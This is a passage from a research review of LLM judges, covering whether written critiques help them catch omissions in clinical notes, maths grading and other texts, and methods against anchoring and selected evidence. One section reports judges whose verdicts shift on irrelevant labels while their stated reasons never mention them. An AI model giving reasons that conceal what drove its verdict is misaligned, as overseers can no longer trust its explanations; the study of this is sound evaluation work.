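The mean scores, 7.8 and 7.4, put the two notes in the right order. If the judge first writes its most likely critique, it writes "complete" for both notes and gives both an 8, so paired discrimination falls from 1 to 0.5. If it draws one critique at random for each note, it orders the pair correctly 27% of the time, ties them 66% of the time and orders them wrongly 7% of the time, for a paired discrimination of 0.60. Averaging over many random critiques would recover the mean scores but take many times the compute.

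Wang and colleagues found this narrowing in every case they measured. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on the larger benchmark, the standard deviation of its probabilities was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.8 and 0.5. With the mean score, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. The table gives accuracy on the larger benchmark when judges scored each answer separately:

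| Judge | Mean score, reasoning first | Mean score, no reasoning | Likeliest mark, reasoning first | Likeliest mark, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 62.7% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 66.0% |

Removing the reasoning added 6.5 points on average when the score was the mean of the judge's probabilities over the possible marks. It added only 1.4 points when the score was the most likely mark, and GPT-4o did slightly worse. The harm from reasoning is therefore mostly a loss of fine detail, which matters to users who can read the probabilities and much less to those who see only a single number.

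The pattern changed when judges had to pick the better of two answers without scoring them. The smaller judges then relied on reasoning. Without reasoning, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on the second benchmark. But the same model reached 81.6% without reasoning when it scored each answer separately.

These are general preferences between answers, and Wang and colleagues did not isolate omissions. Narrowing could plausibly hurt more when evidence is omitted, because the near-chance results on clinical notes suggest that an omission shifts a judge's scores only slightly, and a single critique is most likely to erase small shifts. This is an extrapolation that nobody has tested.

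### Consistency without an explanation

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for critiques in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. A judge is inconsistent on a pair if the swap changes which answer it prefers. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

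The standard prompt asked for a detailed explanation before the verdict. When Feng and colleagues asked for the verdict alone, judges generally became less consistent on the easy set. The effects were mixed on the hard set, where Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52% while DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved.

Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to ability, saying that weaker models need the explanation and top models do not. Their own figures fit this poorly. With explanations, Qwen3-30B, supposedly the weaker judge, was inconsistent on 41.3% of hard pairs, compared with 46.7% for DeepSeek-V3.

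Consistency is also a limited guide to whether a judge catches omissions, since a judge that misses all of them can be perfectly consistent. Across 13 models, the more consistent judges tended to make fewer errors on questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89). But that result compares different models, and a prompt could make a single model more consistent without making it more accurate.

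The conflict with Wang and colleagues is smaller than it seems. Feng and colleagues' judges were choosing between two answers, a task for which the smaller judges in the other experiment also needed their reasoning. Checking a single clinical note is closer to scoring one answer at a time, and for that task the evidence is against writing reasons first.

### Critiques that anchor the verdict

If a critique influences the verdict, an inaccurate critique can make the verdict wrong. A judge that overlooks an omission may write that the note covers all the key findings, then give it a high score to match. Zhang and colleagues suggest that inaccurate critiques anchor weaker judges in this way, which would explain why the small judge trained better models when it gave its verdict first. They did not test this explanation, for instance by planting a false critique and checking whether the verdict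 changed.

A generic critique can also do harm. In the early ChatGPT experiment, the model's comments were mostly negative and much alike across texts. When the model gave its reasons before the score, scores fell and differed less between texts. *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* attributes this to the model attending more to its reasons than to the text. A remark that the text could be more detailed applies equally to an intact note and a flawed version of it, so it makes the judge stricter without helping it tell the two apart.

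The largest drop appears in work by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, who compared the orders on 700 chatbot conversations that experts had rated from 1 to 5 for user satisfaction. Their main measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement with the experts and 0 for chance. Correlations are in brackets:

| Judge | Reason first | Score first | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 (0.476) | 0.564 (0.577) | 0.565 (0.582) |
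| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 (0.590) | 0.587 (0.612) | 0.620 (0.623) |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 (0.710) | 0.733 (0.737) | 0.697 (0.698) |

For all three judges, agreement was lowest when the reason came first. Qwen2.5-14B's sharp drop in agreement is partly a shift in the level or spread of its scores. Alpha penalises a judge for marking everything two points too low, but correlation doesn't, and correlation fell much less. It still fell, so this judge also became worse at telling good conversations from bad ones. Sun and colleagues are promoting a rival method that reads scores from a model's internal state without any written judgment, and the "reason" in their prompt was a single sentence, which is a minimal version of writing the critique first.

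Writing the critique first does less harm to stronger judges. Compared with giving only a score, reasoning first lowered agreement by 0.320 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.043 for Qwen3-14B and 0.007 for Qwen3-Max. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Prometheus-2-7B lost 10.6 points with the mean score when it reasoned first, and GPT-4o lost 0.6. The order made almost no difference to Zhang and colleagues' larger judge. But a smaller loss is a weak reason to use a method meant to improve judging, and the strongest judge did not clearly gain from putting its reasons first in any of these scoring tests.

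*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a stricter form of the procedure, called Proof-Before-Preference. In the first turn, the judge writes a short note on each text for each criterion, including completeness, and cites passages from the source. It cannot revise these notes later. In the second turn, it scores the texts from the notes alone, and in the third it combines the scores into a ranking. The aim is to stop the judge from choosing a favourite and inventing reasons afterwards. The first turn is therefore critical for detecting omissions, because if the judge misses a gap in its notes, it cannot find it when scoring.

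### The missing test on omissions

None of these order comparisons reports results for omissions alone. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they group omissions with other failures. Their judges also had an easier task than most, because each criterion specified which item to look for. A judge reading a clinical note usually has to work out what should be there.

Fox and colleagues measured omissions separately but did not vary the order of critique and verdict. One of their judges used the strongest single prompt they could write by hand for finding omissions, with eight worked examples, and returned free text along with its score. Its paired discrimination was 0.639 on omissions and 0.754 on added or altered content, against 0.585 and 0.895 for the plain scoring judge asked once about support and completeness. The judge with the elaborate prompt did slightly better on omissions but worse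 by a larger margin on added or altered content. Because the instructions, examples and output all differed between the two judges, the written reasons may not have contributed to either difference.

Testing the three orders on the pairs Fox and colleagues released would settle much of this with little effort. A reasoning model would complicate the test because it writes at length before its visible answer, so even a verdict placed first in that answer would come after other writing.

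None of these studies comes close to testing whether writing the critique first helps judges notice selected evidence, because none varied how the judge's evidence was chosen. If critique first mainly makes judges stricter, it should lower their trust in a seller's three hand-picked passes about as much as their trust in three passes drawn at random, and so would not reduce selection neglect.

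## Critiques that mention an omission while the score stays the same

A judge may write that a clinical note leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy and still score the note 8, the same as the complete version. Someone reading only the critique would think the judge had caught the omission.

### An early check on removed facts

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) was an early search for such cases. The researchers made 2,400 altered versions of GPT-4-Turbo's answers to 500 prompts, 1,884 with deliberate errors and 516 with harmless changes such as rewording. GPT-4-Turbo then scored the original and altered answers separately, and it counted as catching an error if it gave the altered answer a lower score. When the two scores were equal, GPT-3.5-Turbo read the judge's explanation and checked whether it reported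 any error.

Three kinds of damage resemble omissions. In each cell of the table, the first number is how many answers received a lower score, and the second is how many more had an error noted in the explanation but no drop in score.

| What the judge had to do | Critical fact removed (69) | Does less than the prompt asked (100) | Vague, irrelevant or lacking context (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and explain | 25 + 0 | 57 + 6 | 30 + 5 |
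| The same, with a rubric | 1 + 10 | 8 + 8 | 2 + 5 |
| Score one named quality | 1 + 20 | 20 + 0 | 1 + 5 |
| Score one named quality, with a rubric | 1 + 16 | 17 + 9 | 0 + 11 |

With a general rubric, the judge lowered the score of one of the 69 answers with a missing fact. It reported an error in ten more but left their scores unchanged. It did neither for the other 58, so failing to notice an error was much more common than reporting one without lowering the score.

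Even the count of ten may be too high, because GPT-3.5-Turbo checked for any reported error, not the planted one specifically. A judge that reports an error in every answer would do well on that check. The counts of 20 and 16 have another explanation. For factual questions, the named quality was hallucination, meaning invented content, so a judge that noticed a missing fact but was scoring only invented content had good reason to leave the score unchanged.

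The judge without a rubric caught far more of the removed facts, 25 of 69 (36%), but it also changed its score for 29% of the harmless alterations. When it gave a score with no explanation, it caught only 4 of the 69 (6%) and changed its score for 17% of the harmless alterations. Asking for an explanation raised detection by more than it raised false alarms. This is modest evidence, from one 2024 model, that critiques help with omissions.

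Doddapaneni and colleagues also gave the judge the intact answer as a reference. The judge still awarded full marks to 36 of the 69 answers with a fact removed, but to none of the 91 with a fact reversed.

### A prompt that orders the judge to search

DeLucia and colleagues more directly tested the effect of prompting a judge to look for gaps. Their smaller dataset, MedExpert, has 540 chatbot answers to 108 questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed the omissions in each answer and graded their harm, and an answer counted as incomplete if any omission was worse than mild. The larger dataset has 1,281 answers from HealthBench, a public benchmark with criteria that physicians wrote for each question. Its labels came partly from a model, because GPT-4.1 checked the answers against these criteria. An answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than three quarters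 of them.

The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with further biomedical training. Each used three rubrics:

- a three-point scale, with 1 for an omission of great clinical significance, 2 for one of little significance and 3 for none
- a five-point scale based on how much harm the omissions could cause
- a checklist of criteria for the particular question, scored as the share of criteria met

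For the two scales, DeLucia and colleagues also wrote the fuller prompt mentioned earlier, which included clinician-marked examples and an instruction to search for missing information. In its explanation, the judge had to identify the medical problem, list what a doctor would consider, state what the answer omitted and then assess how much that mattered. Under both the plain and the fuller prompts, the judge had to give its explanation before the score.

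GPT-5 Mini then compared the judges' explanations with the clinicians' to classify each miss. On the three-point scale, the share of misses in which the judge showed no awareness of the omission fell from 77.0% to 49.9%, while the share in which it noticed the omission but underrated its importance rose by 27.3 percentage points. On the five-point scale, the first share fell from 64.3% to 54.3%, and the second rose by 12.8 points.

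These near-equal changes might suggest that the prompt merely replaced one kind of failure with another. But they are shares of the misses, and the fuller prompt produced fewer misses. The published recall, precision and dataset sizes allow a rough reconstruction for the three-point scale, pooled over all three judges and both datasets:

| | Plain prompt | Fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answers flagged | 15% | 44% |
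| Incomplete answers passed, omission not noticed | 65% | 28% |
| Incomplete answers passed for other reasons | 20% | 28% |
| Complete answers flagged | 10% | 35% |

The fuller prompt made judges notice many more omissions, and many of those led them to flag the answer. But in at least 15% of incomplete answers, the judge noticed the omission and then dismissed it. Detection rose by 29 points and false alarms by 25, so most of the improvement came from judges flagging answers more readily, whether or not anything was missing.

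F1 hides this. For Llama on the three-point scale, it rose from 0.07 to 0.61 on HealthBench. DeLucia and colleagues describe AUC as flat in all cases, which is roughly true on average but not for every judge:

| Judge and scale | HealthBench AUC, plain → fuller | MedExpert AUC, plain → fuller |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, three-point | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.50 → 0.56 |
| OpenBioLLM, three-point | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
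| GPT-5 Mini, three-point | 0.64 → 0.58 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Llama, five-point | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| OpenBioLLM, five-point | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.51 → 0.49 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five-point | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.55 |

AUC rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average gain of less than 0.02. Llama, which had hardly ever used the lowest mark, gained 0.10, which is large enough to suggest that the prompt helped it. GPT-5 Mini, the strongest judge, got worse in three of its four comparisons. The prompt added the instruction, the reasoning steps and the examples all at once, so nobody can tell which of them caused the gains or losses.

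The fuller prompt also changed what judges complained about. A judge told to find something missing can nearly always find something, and on the three-point scale, the share of false alarms in which the judge demanded specialist detail that a patient didn't need rose from 15.4% to 34.4%.

### The checklist and the reasons behind shared verdicts

The checklist gave very different results on the two datasets. On HealthBench, judges used the physicians' criteria and reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. But GPT-4.1 had produced the labels by checking answers against the same criteria, so these figures mainly show that models agree on whether an answer meets a given criterion. On MedExpert, the judges had to generate the checklist themselves, using the two most similar HealthBench questions as examples, and AUC was 0.50 or 0.51, no better than chance. In 80.7% of the checklist's false alarms, the judge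 had flagged a gap that the clinician considered inessential. Models may apply a checklist consistently and still fail because it contains the wrong items.

Judges often gave the wrong reasons even when their verdicts were right. When the judge and clinician both called an answer incomplete, the judge identified all of the clinician's concerns in 24.6% of cases, some in 45.2%, and none in 30.2%. Extra criticisms did not count against the judge. Revising an answer to address the judge's criticisms would often leave the dangerous omission in place.

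The 24.6% figure may make the judges look better than they are. DeLucia and colleagues write that they excluded the circular checklist setting from this analysis, but their published counts add up to 27,135 judgments, which is much closer to the 27,315 expected from all the combinations than to the 23,472 expected without that setting. If the setting was included, about three in ten of the shared "incomplete" verdicts came from judges that were given the physicians' criteria.

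However, automatic checks of reasons can be too harsh. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's assessments of judges' reasons with a human's on 120 examples. The model never accepted a bad reason, but it rejected 12.8% of the good ones, mostly ones about critical omissions. DeLucia and colleagues used a different model, GPT-5 Mini, which may or may not share this fault.

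*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested judges on answers that relied on clauses no longer in force, and the results depended heavily on the scoring rule. When any complaint counted as a catch, Qwen2.5-14B caught 62% of the faults and Gemma 76%. When only complaints that gave the right reason counted, the figures were 33% and 24%. The stricter rule was hard to apply, and a human annotator agreed with the automatic scoring on only 35 of 50 replies.

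### Naming an error and awarding the marks anyway

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides examples from mathematics, where expert marks make the mismatch between critique and score easier to see. Four model judges marked 224 high-school students' answers to 14 exam problems, reasoning through each answer before scoring it. The best judge gave the expert's exact mark 37.9% of the time and was off by two or more marks on 26.3% of answers. On a sample of 50 answers, a second human marker matched the expert 82% of the time and was never off by two or more.

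In three of the cases they describe, Gemini 3 Pro identified the problem and still gave a generous mark:

- A student wrote 2 sin 2x where the correct expression was sin 2x. Gemini called this a "Major Error" but credited the later steps for following from it, and gave 11 out of 14. The expert gave 2.
- A student checked the first few terms of a sequence but did not prove the general pattern, and later made a mistake in a sum. Gemini noted both problems, took off one mark for the missing proof, and gave 10. The expert gave 5.
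- A student left out the algebra behind a correct result. Gemini noted the gap, reasoned that the student must have done the work, and gave full marks. The expert gave 9.

The last two cases involve omissions, and in the final one the judge supplied the missing information itself. Mao and colleagues chose these cases from answers with large disagreements, so the cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

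When a prompt told Gemini to verify the answer before scoring it, the share of marks off by two or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Gemini and Qwen 3.5 Plus, the two most accurate judges, stayed below 40% exact agreement even when shown two marked answers to the same problem.

It is not always clear, though, how much an omission should lower a score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that reached the right conclusions but did not name the relevant section of the law. All three model judges mentioned the missing section but took off little for it. Three human examiners gave the essay 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0, and the marking rules did not settle which of them was right. A tester can say that a judge has underweighted an omission only if there is a standard for how much it should lower the score.

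### Verdicts that change for unstated reasons

The reverse also happens, when something changes the verdict but the critique never mentions it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They attached made-up labels, such as "written in 2025" for one text and "written in 1950" for the other, then swapped the labels and asked again. Since only the labels changed, a judge that ignored them would make the same choices both times.

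The table shows how much the swap changed the share of pairs in which the judge picked the first text, and how often the judge's reasons mentioned the label. Each row covers 100 pairs.

| Judge | Texts | Labels | Change in verdicts | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | New or old | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
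| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | New or old | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Black or white author | 3 points | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories depended heavily on the date, but the date never appeared in its reasons. The author's ethnicity appeared in nearly half of Qwen3-235B's reasons for choosing between factual answers, although the ethnicity label hardly affected its choices. Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, in *The Silent Judge*, found similar unacknowledged effects of date and source labels on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

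*The Judge Who Never Admits* prompted its judges to give the verdict before the reason, so the reasons could not have influenced the verdicts. A date can also be relevant to a factual answer, since knowledge from 1950 may be out of date, but it is harder to defend as a reason for preferring a story.

These results apply to selected evidence only by analogy, because the labels described who wrote a text and when, not how someone chose its contents. They still suggest that a judge's critique is poor evidence of whether the judge accounted for selection. A judge could write that a seller picked the three test results and still give them full weight, or it could give them less weight without mentioning the selection.

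### Three causes of an unchanged verdict

An omission may not affect the verdict because the judge doesn't notice it, notices it but gives it too little weight, or accounts for it in its assessment but not in the final score or label.

Failure to notice was the most common cause of misses in both experiments that looked for it. Across the prompts that DeLucia and colleagues used, it accounted for between 49% and 77% of misses. Newer and stronger judges do not necessarily notice more. Li and colleagues had seven judges choose between a sound answer and one in which a model had planted a flaw. On 30 hard pairs where the flaw was an omission, five of the seven chose the sound answer less than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 76.3%, but scored 36.7% on these pairs. Thirty pairs are too few to rank the judges reliably.

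The fuller medical prompt revealed that the judge gives too little weight to omissions it notices, which also explains the generous marks in mathematics. Telling the judge to search harder cannot fix this. The prompt needs to specify how much each kind of omission should lower the score, with definitions specific enough to separate a missing allergy from a missing pleasantry.

Loss in conversion happens when the scale or the cut-off is too coarse. On the three-point medical scale, a 2 meant a minor omission, but DeLucia and colleagues counted both 2 and 3 as complete. A judge could therefore notice an omission, lower its score from 3 to 2, and still have the answer recorded as "complete". That cut-off is defensible, since omissions that clinicians rated "mild" also counted as complete, but it makes underweighting and loss in conversion hard to tell apart. Doddapaneni and colleagues' rubric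 judges also had only three marks, and widening the scale to five helped slightly.

Coarse scores can hide other differences between answers besides omissions. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared judges' ratings with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher rating in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5-20B did so in 16.9%. Possible remedies are a finer scale, an average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, or a fixed rule that computes the score from separate checks.

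Zhang and colleagues checked whether the critique supports the verdict. That check would catch a judge that calls a note dangerously incomplete but scores it 9. It would miss a judge that calls the missing allergy a minor gap and scores the note 8, because that critique is consistent with the score.

### Editing the critique to find the cause

A tester could separate these causes by changing the critique and checking whether the score changes. After the judge writes a critique of a note with a known omission, the tester adds a sentence to the critique and has the judge continue to its score. One version only states the omission ("The note does not record the penicillin allergy"), and another adds that the omission could seriously harm the patient. The tester records both the written score and the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.

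| Why the original score was too high | Sentence names the omission | Sentence also states the harm | Mean score after either sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission not noticed | Score falls | Score falls | Falls |
| Omission noticed but underweighted | Little change | Score falls | Falls mainly when the harm is stated |
| Assessment lost in conversion | Little change | Little change | Falls slightly |
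| Critique has no influence on the score | No change | No change | No change |

Real judges will not fit these rows perfectly, since one judge can have several of the problems at once. The tester can also make the reverse edit by deleting the sentence that names the omission from a critique and checking whether the score rises. If it doesn't, the sentence was not affecting the score.

The test needs two controls. The first adds an irrelevant sentence to measure how much any edit moves the score. The second adds the sentence about the allergy to the critique of the intact note, where it is false. If the score falls as much as it does for the note with the omission, the judge is relying on its critique without checking it against the note, and it can distinguish the notes only as well as its critiques do.

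Suppose a judge deducts two points whenever its critique claims a serious omission, and otherwise scores the notes equally. Its critiques make that claim for 60% of flawed notes and, independently, for 40% of their intact twins. The flawed note scores lower in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, and the two tie in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%. Counting each tie as half, paired discrimination is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. More accurate critiques would raise this figure, but a larger deduction would not.

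None of these studies ran such a test. The closest is the label swap by Marioriyad and colleagues, which also kept the texts the same and changed only the sentences attached to them. The clinical notes and severity grades that Fox and colleagues released would suit the test well. The tester would need a model that can continue from an edited critique, or would have to supply the critique in a new prompt. With a reasoning model, editing the visible critique may come too late to affect the score.

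The same method could test for selection neglect in the example of the seller with ten tests. One version of the added sentence would give the seller's selection rule, and the other would describe a random draw. Only the first should lower the judge's estimate.

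## Arguing the opposite and asking how the evidence was chosen

Telling a judge to search for omissions tends to make it stricter about every text. "Consider the opposite" is a less one-sided instruction. The judge forms a first impression, writes down reasons why it could be wrong, and then gives its verdict. A judge that thinks a clinical note is complete has to argue that something important is missing, while one that thinks the note is incomplete has to argue that nothing important is missing. In principle, the procedure can correct false alarms as well as missed omissions.

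### The method in people

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several errors of judgment to people's failure to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They either explicitly told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility prominent. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected judgments more than asking participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

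Later work applied the method to anchoring, in which people's numerical estimates drift towards a number they have just considered. In the classic demonstration, people first said whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was above or below a number from a wheel of fortune. They then guessed the share, and the average guess was 45% among those who got 65% on the wheel and 25% among those who got 10%.

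Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested arguing the opposite on 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought a dented ten-year-old Opel to their workplaces and told some of them he thought it should sell for 2,800 German marks, and others 5,000. Half the experts had to list arguments against the price they heard before estimating the car's value, and that price influenced their estimates less than those of the other half.

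The proposed explanation is that people test whether the suggested number, or anchor, could be right, which brings supporting facts to mind, and then base their estimate on the facts they recall most easily. Listing counterarguments makes the opposing facts just as easy to recall. Effort alone isn't enough. In earlier experiments that Mussweiler and colleagues cite, neither prizes for accuracy nor warnings that named the direction of the error reduced anchoring. In another, people estimated a Republican's chance of winning the next presidential election after comparing it with the last two digits of their social security number. Anchoring disappeared among those who first gave a reason against what the anchor implied, but not among those who gave a reason for it.

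In a second study, Mussweiler and colleagues found that the effects of the anchor and of the counterarguments were additive. This suggests that counterarguments shift judgments away from the anchor without removing its effect, so they could also shift them too far.

The experts could see the car and already knew the facts that the counterarguments brought to mind. A judge with the consultation transcript is in a similar position because it can go back and find the penicillin allergy, but a judge with only a seller's three test results has no further facts to draw on.

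### Anchoring in language models

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested other remedies on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They used 12 questions from a forecasting game, asking each one 30 times per condition. One question asked for the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and then one player's forecast, either 60°F or 76°F. The table shows the gap between the model's average answers after the two forecasts. A model that copied the forecasts would produce a gap of 16 degrees.

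| Added instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 15.3 |
| Reason step by step | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| State general principles first | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| Ignore the forecast | 13.9 | 15.6 |
| Reflect and correct the answer | 15.0 | 14.9 |

None of the instructions helped much on this question, and Lou and Sun found no significant improvement across the 12 questions. When they then showed GPT-4 both forecasts at once, its answer was 68.5°F, close to its answer of 68°F with no forecast. On eight of the 12 questions, showing both forecasts brought GPT-4's answer back close to its answer without forecasts.

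These were the questions on which the two forecasts lay on either side of GPT-4's unanchored answer. On the other four, its answers after seeing both forecasts stayed well away from its unanchored ones. On one of them, GPT-4 answered 6 without a forecast and 10 with both. The Ottawa result is also ambiguous, because 68 is the midpoint of 60 and 76, so a model that averaged the forecasts would give the same answer as one that ignored them. And the benchmark was the model's own earlier answer, which may have been wrong.

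Still, the remedy that worked differed from the others in a way that matters for judges. Lou and Sun gave the model the opposing number, whereas the failed instructions left it to correct itself without new information.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found anchoring on 22% to 61% of questions across 11 models. They tested remedies on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the models to think carefully slightly raised the share of anchored questions for both, and giving them an extra turn to improve the answer also raised it. The most promising prompt had the model set out a standard for its answer before answering, much as the students who thought about their criteria before seeing a bicycle were less prone to neglect omissions. This prompt cut the share from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama but left Qwen at about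 40%.

### Asking for several estimates

Another related method asks the model for several answers, in the hope that they will cover more possibilities than one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared a single estimate with the weighted average of five. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings. The tasks covered anchoring, hindsight, the use of background rates, the probability of combined events, and the influence of default options.

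Asking for five estimates helped some models and hurt others. On Jhang's anchoring index, where 0 means no pull and 1 means that answers move as far as the anchors do, it reduced Qwen3-8B's susceptibility to random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. In another task, the prompt stated that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. Of 45 preregistered tests, not all of which compared the two formats, only the one showing gpt-oss-120b's deterioration found an effect clearly above the size Jhang had set in advance as meaningful.

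A follow-up used four other model configurations and problems with exact answers. Its figures are average errors in percentage points:

| What the prompt requested | Updating a probability on new evidence | Combining the rates of two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| The arithmetic in steps, then an estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

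Several estimates helped with the second kind of problem, although most of the gain in the weighted version came from one model. They made the answers worse for the first kind, which is closer to what a buyer has to do with a seller's test results. Working through the arithmetic helped with both kinds.

One of Jhang's examples suggests why making more estimates need not bring in more possibilities. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher was also a long-haul truck driver in a birdwatching club. Its five estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%, so it had varied its first impression without arguing against it.

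### Arguing for each option

A model can also argue for every possible answer before it chooses. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More Bias, Less Bias*, had three 7-billion-parameter models write a supporting argument for each option in a multiple-choice question, as if that option were correct, and then choose an answer with all the arguments in view. This method was more accurate than answering directly in 12 of 15 combinations of model and test, less accurate in two and equally accurate in one. The average gain was just under three points.

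The largest gain was 11.7 points, for Gemma-7B on a test of common sense, but ordinary step-by-step reasoning gained 11.0 points on the same test. Vu and colleagues report that all their improvements were statistically significant, but one was a gain of only 0.1 points on 1,838 questions, which cannot be significant.

A judge could use the same procedure by arguing first that a note is complete and then that it is not. Its task would be harder than the one these models had, because the judge would have to work out what is missing rather than choose from multiple-choice options that include the right answer.

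Debate gives the opposing arguments to other copies of the model. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, compared it with several alternatives. In their finance task, a model had to decide whether a sentence from a US central bank meeting favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. The prompt also contained one or more nudges towards the wrong answer, such as a statement that most people choose it. The table shows average accuracy over four kinds of nudging:

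| Remedy | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-70B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 61.5% | 83.5% | 62.0% |
| Debate between copies | 45.5% | 61.0% | 83.4% | 49.8% |
| Feedback on its own answer | 44.8% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 61.7% |
| Warning about bias | 54.9% | 72.0% | 86.6% | 70.4% |
| Model rewrites the prompt | 62.0% | 92.5% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| Model identifies the bias, then rewrites, repeatedly | 85.3% | 95.0% | 89.2% | 84.3% |

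Debate did not help any of the four models on average, but repeated rewriting, Lyu and colleagues' own method, helped all of them. Rewriting works by finding and neutralising the sentence that contains the nudge, and there is no such sentence when evidence has been omitted.

The experiment also rewards suspicion, because every nudge pointed to the wrong answer. A model that always distrusted what most people thought would have scored well, even though it would go wrong whenever most people were right.

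*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) applies a similar idea to judges. In its two-pass procedure, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for possible bias and then reconsiders it. A simpler version adds a warning about a particular bias to the original prompt. For every bias except position bias, the paper measures how often the judge selects the correct output in samples with a planted bias. This does not measure how often the second pass overturns sound verdicts on ordinary samples.

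These studies leave open whether arguing the opposite helps a judge separate complete texts from incomplete ones. Jhang, Lou and Sun, and Vu and colleagues tested answers to questions, and Lyu and colleagues tested decisions under planted nudges. With an omission, unlike an anchor or a nudge, nothing in the text pulls the judge towards the wrong verdict.

### Asking how someone chose the evidence

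A judge could also argue against a seller's three passing results, but it would have no facts to support its argument. Prompts about selection address the problem more directly. They can tell the judge who chose the evidence, or ask it what an opponent would have shown or how many results the seller left out.

Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean the ability to allow for a speaker's motives. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes it as using beliefs about a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives to judge how far the speaker's words should change one's mind. People have some of this ability. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a finding that people consider scientific research less credible after learning that it was privately funded. Discounting such research in general is a start, but the right discount depends on what the speaker could have left out.

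The seller from earlier shows three passes whenever at least three tests pass. If the seller ran ten tests, the probability that the product is good is 51%, but a judge that treats the passes as a fair sample estimates it at 80%.

**Who chose the evidence.** Suppose the prompt states that the seller picked the results to impress buyers. The judge now knows the rule but not the number of tests. If it considers three, five and ten tests equally likely, it can average the chances of seeing three passes:

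- good product: (0.512 + 0.942 + 0.9999) / 3 ≈ 0.818
- bad product: (0.125 + 0.500 + 0.945) / 3 ≈ 0.523

The probability that the product is good is then 0.818 / (0.818 + 0.523), or about 61%. This is reasonable given what the judge knows, but too low if the seller ran three tests and too high if the seller ran ten.

Suppose an opponent sees the same ten results and shows three failures whenever there are at least three. If the opponent shows three failures, the ten tests contain three to seven passes. The probability of such a result is 0.322 for a good product and 0.891 for a bad one, so the probability that the product is good drops from 51% to 27%. If the opponent cannot find three failures, it rises from 51% to 93%.

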